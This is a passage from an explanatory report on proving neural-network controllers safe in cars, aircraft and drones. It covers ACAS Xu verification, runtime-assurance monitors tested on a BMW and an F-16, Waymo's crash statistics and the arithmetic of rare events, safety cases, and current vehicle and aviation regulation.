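2. It starts from all possible collisions, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other at the same altitude, and calculates which states could have led there one second earlier.
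3. It repeats this until no earlier states remain, which proves safety, or until it reaches a state in which the aircraft are still outside the system's range of about 18.5 kilometres. Bak and Tran then replay that encounter without rounding to confirm the collision.

They usually found a confirmed collision in less than a minute. In one case, one aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the network turned it back into danger. Random testing was much less effective. In encounters where the aircraft were also changing their relative altitude, it found about one collision in every 21 million simulations.

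Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the version with rounded inputs, and only at restricted speeds. One proof applies only when the controlled aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), which few drones reach. At 964 feet per second, Bak and Tran found another collision in the original system. The other proof covers a single pair of lower speeds, 200 feet per second for the controlled aircraft and 185 for the one it must avoid.

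The published standard for ACAS Xu specifies 5 GB of lookup tables rather than a neural network, according to *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025). The standard therefore avoids errors from neural compression, but a table can still contain poor advice. In the paper's simulations, two aircraft using ACAS Xu sometimes kept turning away from each other and back again without ever reaching their destinations. Flight testing of the wider ACAS X family continues. *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that the company tested ACAS X logic in flight while the US aviation regulator was finalising certification standards.

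### Proofs and hardware results compared

The F1/10 is the only machine in the table for which researchers proved a closed-loop property of a network and then ran the same network on hardware. Full-size cars have also driven with formal checks, but those checks cover the planned manoeuvres, not the network.

| Platform | State variables in the model | Sensor input | Horizon | What the proof covers | Result on hardware |
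|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1/10 car | 4 | 21 lidar rays | 7 s | Ten of the twelve networks that drove the car, in a hallway without reflections | 109 of 120 runs safe with reflective surfaces covered, 72 of 120 in the unmodified hallway |
| Crazyflie quadrotor | 7 | Position from motion capture | Whole flight | A bound on tracking error, not rigorous for the controller that flew | Stayed within the bound |
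| JetBot | None | Camera, 112 × 112 pixels | None | Nothing; robustness checks failed or gave very loose bounds | No test drive reported |
| Boeing taxiing aircraft | 2 | Camera | 16 s to reach the centre region, then unlimited | A taxiing network with an image generator as its camera, in separate work | Backup software avoided an obstacle and stopped when the camera was obscured |
| MRZR off-road vehicle | None for the lidar component | Lidar | None | Properties of the component that identifies ground | Component outperformed a baseline |
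| Underwater vehicle | 4 | Two numbers derived from its position and heading | 30 s | A simulation model | Separate trial of learned components on a seafloor inspection |
| Cessna 208 | 8 network inputs | Positions and speeds of both aircraft | 400 s plan | Individual responses of a Boeing collision avoidance network | Demonstration flights in 2021, with a monitor and backup planner |
| ACAS Xu networks | 8 | Exact positions and speeds | Whole encounter | A version with rounded inputs, for restricted speeds only; the original has collisions | The standard specifies lookup tables instead |

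## Proving a monitor instead of the network

A complete proof for one of the small F1/10 networks took days of processor time, and the networks in a robotaxi are far too large to verify the same way. Engineers can instead leave the network unproved and add a runtime monitor that overrides it when necessary. The proof then covers only the monitor and the manoeuvre it switches to.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides this design into a primary controller, responsible for performance, and a separate mechanism that enforces the safety limits. The primary controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot.

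### Keeping a way out

The monitor repeats four steps, usually several times per second:

1. It receives the network's next command or short plan.
2. It predicts where the machine could be if it followed that command until the next check.
3. It checks that a fallback manoeuvre from there, such as braking to a standstill, would avoid every unsafe state and end somewhere the machine can safely remain.
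4. If the check succeeds, the monitor lets the command through and stores the new fallback. Otherwise the machine carries out the fallback from the previous check.

In an invented example, a car drives toward a wall at 14 m/s while its network keeps commanding constant speed. The monitor runs every 0.25 seconds, and the car travels 3.5 metres between checks. The fallback brakes at 4 m/s², which stops the car in 14² / (2 × 4) = 24.5 metres.

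| Gap now | Gap at the next check | Distance needed to brake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 m | 28.5 m | 24.5 m | Command allowed |
| 28.5 m | 25 m | 24.5 m | Command allowed |
| 25 m | 21.5 m | 24.5 m | Car brakes now |

The car stops half a metre from the wall. An ordinary emergency-braking system might trigger when a collision is 1.5 seconds away, which here means a gap of 21 metres. With the same brakes, the car would then hit the wall at 5.3 m/s (19 km/h). Real emergency systems brake harder and prevent many crashes, but a trigger based on time to collision does not guarantee enough room to stop.

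The property to prove is:

*If a safe fallback exists at one check, then, whatever the network commands, the machine avoids every unsafe state until the next check, and a safe fallback exists at that check too.*

A parked car has a safe fallback because it can stay where it is. The property then keeps the car safe from each check to the next, however long the trip. In the terms used earlier, the states with a working fallback form an invariant set.

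This statement has to hold for every possible command, so it does not include the network's parameters. The proof is the same for a network with 1,821 parameters as for one with 10 billion. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers can change the primary controller without repeating the safety proof, which would suit fleets that receive frequent software updates.

*SanDRA* (2025) takes this to an extreme by letting a large language model suggest driving actions. The software uses reachability analysis to check the suggestions in order until it finds one that is safe, and it computes fail-safe plans in parallel.

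A monitor can override the network without using the emergency manoeuvre. Prebet and colleagues describe two ways to apply the formula they derived for highway driving. A tool called VeriPhy replaces an unsafe action with that manoeuvre, and it generates the monitor's code and a proof that the computer's arithmetic is correct. Justified Speculative Control instead chooses the network's highest-scoring action among those the formula allows. If acceleration scores highest but the formula forbids it, the car may be able to hold its speed instead of braking.

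### Online verification on a BMW

Checking a manoeuvre while the vehicle is driving requires a much faster calculation than the proofs described so far. Matthias Althoff has worked on this problem for more than a decade. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich later built a monitor that accepts plans from any driving software. Pek and Althoff describe the monitor and its tests in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*.

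The monitor first computes every place that other road users could legally occupy over the next few seconds. It then finds the last moment on the planned route when the car could still escape by braking or swerving into the next lane. It plans a fail-safe trajectory that starts at that moment and avoids every place the others could legally reach.

Several simplifications make this fast. Only the other road users need reachable sets, and their models are simple. The planner handles the car's motion along the road and across it as separate problems, each with four state variables and linear equations. Both problems are convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. The safe following distance grows with the square of speed, so Pek and Althoff approximate it with straight segments that never underestimate it.

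On average, predicting the other road users' movements took 20.1 milliseconds and planning took 16.1. If the solver fails to find a new fail-safe trajectory, the car uses the previous one, so a failed calculation makes the ride slower and less comfortable but no less safe.

Pek and Althoff made 127 test runs with a BMW 7-series at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h). They describe three situations in detail:

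- A deliberately malicious planner chose random speeds and made the car weave. It accelerated to about 10 m/s toward a foam model of a car. The monitor allowed seven seconds of this plan, then braked the BMW to a standstill just in front of the model.
- A simulated car cut in and braked hard. The BMW swerved onto the shoulder.
- A foam pedestrian, with simulated movement, stepped into the road. The BMW swerved into the next lane, passed the pedestrian and stopped.

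The car stayed safe in all 127 runs, none of which took place in real traffic. Even if the runs were representative of real driving, they would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 2.3%. The more important result is that a real car could follow the fail-safe trajectories, because the proof relies on this. Pek and Althoff say safety margins could cover the remaining tracking errors, but that this was not the focus of their work.

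### The price of caution

A monitor can be perfectly safe by never letting the car move, so how often it intervenes needlessly matters as much as how many crashes it prevents. To estimate the number of needless interventions, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route near Munich in afternoon traffic. They then ran the monitor on the recordings, treating the driver's inputs as the plans to be checked.

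In the drive with the most interventions, the monitor made 6,157 checks and would have intervened at 101 of them, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each of the 101 by hand. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they give.

| Reason for intervening | Checks | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Justified |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
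| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | Needless |
| Solver failed to find a fail-safe trajectory | 14 | Needless |
| Car ahead turned into a parking area outside the map | 7 | Needless |

Only 29 of the 101 interventions responded to something the driver or a pedestrian did. The others came from limits of the sensors, the model or the solver.

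The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed it immediately. If the checks came every 0.25 seconds, the planner's time step, an intervention of that length covers seven checks, and the 54 needless checks represent at least eight separate interventions, or about one every two kilometres. At that rate, a Waymo ride of average length in California would have about three. The other three drives had fewer interventions. Adding right-of-way rules to the model could remove more than half of the needless checks. A learned planner might trigger the monitor more or less often than this driver did.

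Althoff was more positive about a later version, which Pek, Manzinger and colleagues describe in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020). He says in TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that the safety module did not reduce driving performance in simulations.

The choice of fallback also affects how often the monitor intervenes. From 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), a car takes 1.7 seconds to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s² and 7 seconds at 2 m/s². Pedestrians who walk at up to 2 m/s could move 3.5, 7 or 14 metres in these times, so with a gentler fallback the monitor must treat many more people as possible obstacles. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes this trade-off and uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

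Hobbs and colleagues caution that run time assurance does not replace confidence in the primary controller, which here is the network. If the network constantly produced unsafe plans, the monitor would keep the robot safe, but the robot would spend much of its trip in emergency manoeuvres.

### Monitors in the air

Military aviation has used this idea for years. The US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in autumn 2014, and Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved an F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times normal gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It was monitoring a person, but a monitor can check a neural network's commands in the same way.

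Learned agents have flown a modified F-16, the X-62A. The US Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flight tests against simulated opponents in December 2022. An official credited the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting engineers update the agents and fly them again within hours. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. In later dogfights, the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 mph. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight.

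These flights show that a safety layer makes it practical to test rapidly changing learned software on a fighter jet. They are weaker evidence for proved monitors, because none of these accounts describes a formal proof of the safety trip system. A safety pilot was also on board to take over (DARPA, 2023).

A proved monitor flew on the same aircraft in September 2024, but with a human at the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested software called Guardrails in 14 scenarios over five flights. Its fallback is a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly simulates this turn from the current state and calculates a margin, which measures how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit. It then mixes the two sets of commands:

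command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, with λ = e^(−β × margin)

The constant β sets how early the fallback takes effect. With β = 2, for example, the fallback has a weight of 14% at a margin of 1 and 82% at a margin of 0.1. At a margin of zero, it has full control. The proof shows that this rule keeps the modelled aircraft inside the region from which the turn is safe.

The turn takes a lot of space. Its radius is speed² / (*g* × tan(bank angle)), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At an illustrative speed of 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is 2.4 kilometres and half a circle takes 37 seconds. At 75 degrees, a bank the aircraft reached in one test, the radius falls to 1.1 kilometres, but the pilot feels 3.9 times normal gravity, just below the tests' limit of 4.

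The pilot deliberately tried to cross a virtual fence, an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. Guardrails kept the aircraft within all three boundaries, but the measured load on the aircraft exceeded its limits by fractions of *g*. In the eight-variable model, the load follows the command with a simple delay and cannot overshoot, so limiting the command is enough to prove that the load stays within bounds. The real aircraft responded in a more complicated way, so the property proved for the model did not hold exactly in flight.

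Guardrails also had drawbacks. It began to act fairly far above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed near the limit as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. A stronger fallback would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control.

Other projects combine a learned controller with a monitor in simulation or on smaller machines. The table compares them with the full-scale tests.

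| Test | Primary controller | Monitor | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich driving tests | Any planner, including a random one | Safety proof assumes other road users obey traffic rules | Full-size car |
| X-62A dogfights | Learned agents | Safety trip system and a safety pilot; no proof described | Full-size jet |
| Guardrails | Human pilot | Safety proof for an eight-variable model | Full-size jet |
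| *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) | Neural network | Collision avoidance designed on a simpler model | Detailed X-62A simulation |
| Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* | Neural networks | Limits on position and velocity | Drones standing in for spacecraft |

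The Boeing collision avoidance flights came close to combining a learned controller with a monitor on a full-size aircraft. Cofer explains that the monitor predicted the other aircraft's path, compared it with the network's plan and a backup plan, and selected one of the two plans. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the team used formal methods to generate critical components of the safety software for an earlier taxiing demonstration. Correctly generated code removes one source of error, but it doesn't prove that the aircraft always has a safe way out.

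### Do commercial robots have proved monitors?

Waymo gives the clearest public description of a similar layer, the onboard trajectory check described earlier, but mentions no formal proof for it. According to Waymo, the world decoder generates both the trajectories and the signals for validating them. The layer therefore seems to depend at least partly on the learned system it is meant to check.

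NVIDIA's confidence-based switch to a rule-based system does not provide the guarantee above either, unless confidence always drops while a safe manoeuvre is still possible. Other operators, including makers of drones and delivery robots, may have unpublished proofs.

In aviation, the reported evidence for comparable systems also comes mainly from tests, such as the ACAS X flights (Military & Aerospace Electronics). NASA has flown small drones with a risk monitor that runs independently of the autopilot (Ancel, 2024). If the risk becomes too high, the drone can start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or a pilot can intervene. This independence makes a single software fault less likely to disable both the monitor and the autopilot, but it does not prove that the contingency manoeuvre is safe.

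### What the monitor still has to get right

Proving a monitor instead of the network is a large gain because the proof no longer gets harder with a larger network or a longer trip. Most of the remaining difficulty comes from perception, other people's behaviour and the choice of fallback.

Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its sensors' field of view. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the monitor can approve a plan that hits that person. A monitor with its own sensors might detect the pedestrian, but one that uses the network's list of objects will repeat the mistake.

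The monitor must also allow for people the sensors cannot detect yet. Suppose a parked van limits the clear view to 10 metres. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² can then drive at no more than about 28 km/h if it is to stop in time, even if whatever is hidden stands still.

A monitor has to assume limits on how other road users will move, just as a proof about a network does. The Munich tests assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, which a running child exceeds. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues call their guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. A monitor also doesn't check anything missing from its specification, such as a rule about closed lanes.

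A monitor can check at runtime whether its model still fits, but it also needs a way to respond when the model doesn't. Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator's traffic differed from their model so often that a strict check would have switched off the protection in most states. They relaxed the check to its most safety-critical parts, which kept the monitor useful, but the original proof no longer covered everything the monitor did.

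The fallback depends on where the robot operates. Stopping suits a pavement robot away from a crossing, but it can leave a car standing in a freeway lane. Pek and Althoff exclude vehicles behind the car in its own lane from the calculation, because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. The guarantee therefore does not protect passengers from a distracted truck driver behind them. A better fallback would end on the shoulder, but the monitor would have to check at every moment that a free stretch of shoulder was within reach.

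Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace as the fallback for an aeroplane, since it cannot stop in flight. A multirotor can hover instead. In the outdoor tests that preceded the F-16 flights, Guardrails brought a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h to a stop before it crossed a virtual fence. That monitor treated a near standstill inside the fence as safe, and its 13-variable model did not include the battery. A delivery drone's monitor would also have to confirm throughout the flight that the drone had enough charge to reach a clear landing spot.

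## How fielded robots are shown to be safe

Waymo describes no formal proof for its networks or for the layer that checks their plans. Its main public evidence of safety is a count of crashes, which it compares with the record of human drivers. Regulators use such counts too, but a new vehicle has no record yet, so before launch regulators have to rely on tests and the manufacturer's written argument that it is safe.

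### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
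| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo's counts come from crash reports that NHTSA requires of all operators, and they include crashes that were another driver's fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive.

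Waymo also adjusts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply the correction to its figures for serious injuries and airbags.

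The human injury crash rate also varies much more between cities than Waymo's does. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo has 0.56 and 0.67. Waymo's reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), mostly because the human rate is higher there.

Reductions also differ by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these make up almost half of its injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault. If other drivers hit its cars from behind in many of these crashes, better software could prevent only some of them.

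The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts all crashes serious enough for a police report, with or without injuries. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but that comparison covers a longer period and leaves out crashes without injuries.

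Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is sceptical of the institute's result because data on automated vehicles is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Quartz (2026) also reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that have already been mapped. The record therefore provides little evidence about safety on country roads or in a city where Waymo has just arrived.

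The comparison is also with an average over all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter standard. Waymo uses one as a reference in some of its simulations but cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

### The arithmetic of rare events

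Suppose crashes of some kind happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability of driving *N* miles without one is

*P*(no crash in *N* miles) = e^(−*rN*)

If *r* is high, a clean record over a long distance is very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the probability of a clean record is exactly 5%:

e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*

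If a fleet has driven 3 million miles without a serious crash, its operator can claim with 95% confidence that the rate of such crashes is at most one per million miles. Coco's delivery robots have travelled a little over a million miles, so even if they had had no serious crashes, the company could only claim a rate of at most about three per million miles.

NHTSA estimated 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2024, and the rate fell to around 1.1 in 2025. To show that a robot's rate is no higher than 1.1, its fleet has to drive

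3 / 0.000000011 ≈ 273 million miles

without a death. Waymo's total through June is almost exactly this distance. However, the calculation only works for a fleet without a single death, and any death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show at most 1.1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / *N* | 273 million |
| 1 | 4.74 / *N* | 431 million |
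| 2 | 6.30 / *N* | 573 million |
| 3 | 7.75 / *N* | 705 million |

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It also advises against using a national average as the benchmark. The US rate includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all, so the right benchmark for the streets it drives on could be higher or lower than 1.1.

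A small improvement is much harder to demonstrate. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, and human drivers would have caused *m* deaths over the same distance. The fleet would cause around 0.8*m* deaths, with a standard deviation of about √(0.8*m*). For the difference to be significant at the 95% level, 0.2*m* must exceed 1.645 × √(0.8*m*), which requires *m* to be at least 54. Human drivers would cause that many deaths over 4.9 billion miles, a distance that would take a fleet almost 24 years to cover at 4 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo was driving in February.

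Large improvements in more frequent outcomes show up much sooner. With three crashes that caused serious injury or death, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with 58 for human drivers, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

### When the software changes

These totals combine all of Waymo's driverless miles across many software versions, and the next version may behave differently. The hardware also changes. Waymo introduced the Ojai only in May 2026, so older cars must account for most of the 271 million miles.

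Waymo replies that its fleet has grown so fast that recent miles make up a large share of the total, and that splitting the data would make each part less informative. It adds that researchers studying automatic emergency braking routinely combine systems from several manufacturers. Combining data is reasonable for estimating how a technology has performed on average, but a passenger getting into a car with new software needs to know how safe that version is.

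The objection is more serious for some types of crash than for others. The table gives the distance a new version would have to drive without an event to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, assuming the whole fleet ran it and drove 4 million miles a week.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |
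| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3.6 weeks |
| Death (US average) | 0.011 | 273 million | 68 weeks |

If a version of Waymo's software injured people more often than human drivers do, Waymo could detect this within days, or within weeks if it first released the version to a small part of the fleet. It would probably replace the version long before it had enough data to make the same comparison for deaths.

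Waymo uses simulation and other tests to judge a new version before deployment. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The reconstructions only cover crashes that people caused, so they don't test for mistakes that only a robot would make.

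Crash statistics can also miss a fault completely. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes without hitting anything, so these incidents were not counted as crashes. The statistics exclude freeways anyway.

### Crash records and proofs

A crash record reflects driving conditions that are hard to model in a proof, such as real camera input, rain, and people who break traffic rules, without anyone having to write equations for them. It also covers the whole system, including the remote staff. A hazard that no engineer has thought of still raises the crash rate if it is common enough to cause injuries.

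But a crash record is an average, so a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes overall can still fail every time it meets one unusual junction. A proof, by contrast, covers every state in its initial set, however rarely a vehicle enters it. For the ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran's backward search quickly found collisions that random testing almost never produced and that test flights would have been very unlikely to reveal.

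Proofs are also available earlier than crash data. An engineer can prove that a braking rule is safe before the first vehicle leaves the factory, whereas Waymo's injury figures depend on about 183 injury crashes that have already happened. If a developer replaces a network behind a proved monitor, the proof remains valid, but the developer has to collect crash data again, at least for rare events.

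### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until each one is specific enough to support with a test, an analysis or a record. A proof fits naturally into a safety case because it only has to support one of the smaller claims.

An invented example for the pavement robot from earlier, which stops within 1.3 metres from walking pace, could start with the claim that it does not run into people standing on the pavement:

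| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot detects anyone in its path at least 2 metres ahead | 3,000 recorded encounters without a miss |
| When it detects someone, the monitor stops it before contact | Proof for a plant model |
| The brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² on wet paving | Brake tests |

The proof in the second row depends on the claims in the other two. By the 3/*N* rule, 3,000 encounters without a miss show only that the robot misses no more than one person in 1,000. A robot that passes 500 people a day could still miss one every two days, though not every miss leads to contact. A better proof would not lower this limit, which would take either more encounters without a miss or a second, independent sensor.

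UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for a vehicle without a driver should cover. It lists many hazards and topics to consider but does not prescribe particular tests or set a pass mark. A developer may use a proof as evidence but does not have to.

The goal of Waymo's safety case is an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company divides the hazards into groups, sets acceptance criteria and evaluates each new version against those criteria before release. The crash statistics are a later check on whether this process works. An outsider can recalculate the statistics from public data, but would need access to the safety case to judge how well its evidence supports its claims.

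### Rules for road vehicles

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. Regulation 185 is mainly for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Countries with different systems, such as the United States, can also use the second text, a global technical regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the global regulation took about ten years to finish and is built around the safety case instead of a single performance measure.

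Regulation 185 is still legally a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, it covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. These categories do not include pavement robots or drones.

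Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, and test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. They will also have to monitor the vehicles after launch. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they must show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is vaguer than Waymo's comparison with the average driver, though it sounds stricter. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard, and would not presume any approach to be better than another. One manufacturer could use crash statistics and another a formula such as RSS, which a verifier can check.

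According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the texts said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. This suits learned systems, since a developer could train a network to pass a fixed list of tests. It also gives assessors of the safety case a lot of discretion. If a safety case contains a closed-loop proof, for example, they will need to judge whether the proof's initial set covers the conditions on the road.

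Countries can go further than the draft UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a statement by China's representative that China's own regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions. The European Union already has an approval rule for fully automated vehicles. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems are so complex that tests alone are not enough, so manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risks.

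In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA collects crash reports and can order recalls, so most federal oversight happens after a vehicle is on the road. In January 2026 the agency requested comments on the global text, including how it could relate to future US rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country is expected to begin adopting such a text once the forum approves it, but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing. The notice's list of the text's main contents does not include a mathematical proof.

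California has stricter rules, which its DMV announced on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, along with a safety case that covers hardware, software and operational readiness. Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the state's utilities commission, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

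The test miles can establish little about the rate of injury crashes. By the 3/*N* rule, the 95% upper bound after 50,000 miles without an injury crash is 60 per million miles, 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. After 500,000 such miles it is 6 per million, still 1.6 times the human rate. The test miles can expose a vehicle that makes frequent mistakes, but the safety case has to provide nearly all the evidence about rare ones. A proof could be useful in the safety case, but the published accounts of the rules do not mention requiring one.

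### Drones and Part 108

US drone companies still need individual approvals to fly beyond the pilot's line of sight. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace these approvals. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and had a legal deadline of 7 December.

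Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA. The proposal doesn't require a proof about a learned controller, but it would affect what such a proof could assume, because it would change who has to give way. Drones must currently keep clear of crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, but not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas.

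Outside those exceptions, a proof could then assume that an aircraft without a transmitter will avoid the drone, just as RSS assumes that the driver behind will keep a safe distance. This would make the proof much simpler, because the drone cannot easily detect such an aircraft. But the collision risk might not fall, since the pilot of a small aeroplane may not see a delivery drone in time. The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to gather more comments on this part of the proposal. Ryan adds that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

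*Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) argues that the rule could allow routine deliveries and inspections, and that its success depends on a sound safety architecture.

### Aviation standards for machine learning

Aviation has the strongest reason to accept proofs, because its safety targets are far stricter than any test programme can demonstrate. On large aeroplanes, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*N* rule, showing this through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

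Authorities examine how engineers design and check a system. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main aviation software standard, lets developers of conventional software replace some tests with formal proofs. The main standard also calls for tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. Tracing doesn't work for a neural network, because no requirement explains why one of its weights is 0.31 and not 0.35.

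The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Applicants must show, among other things, that small changes in a network's input do not cause large changes in its output, and they may use formal methods to do so. EASA tried this with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in 2023, on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. Such a proof covers only the network and uses no plant model. The 2024 guidance also does not cover systems that act without human oversight, as a delivery company would want its drones to do.

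The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. Its drafts cover networks that stop learning before they enter service. The drafts set out a process for specifying the task, choosing the data, training the network and verifying the result, but do not require a closed-loop proof.

| Rule or standard | Main evidence | Proof about a learned component |
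|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Safety case | Optional evidence |
| UN Regulation 185 (draft) and global technical regulation | Safety management, safety case, tests, monitoring | Optional evidence |
| EU approval of fully automated vehicles | Tests and documentation of risks | Optional evidence |
| US federal vehicle rules | Self-certification, crash reports, recalls | Absent |
| California vehicle rules | Test miles and safety case | Optional evidence |
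| FAA Part 108 (proposed) | Declared compliance with industry standards | Absent |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Controlled development and verification of the network | Credited as one way to show stability |
| SAE/EUROCAE standard (drafts) | Controlled development process | Not required |

The difference between optional and credited evidence affects how much testing developers must do. Under DO-333, a proof can replace some of an aircraft software company's testing. In California, a robotaxi company that proves its monitor safe must still drive the same 50,000 miles in each phase of testing.

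## Is the research converging on deployable systems?

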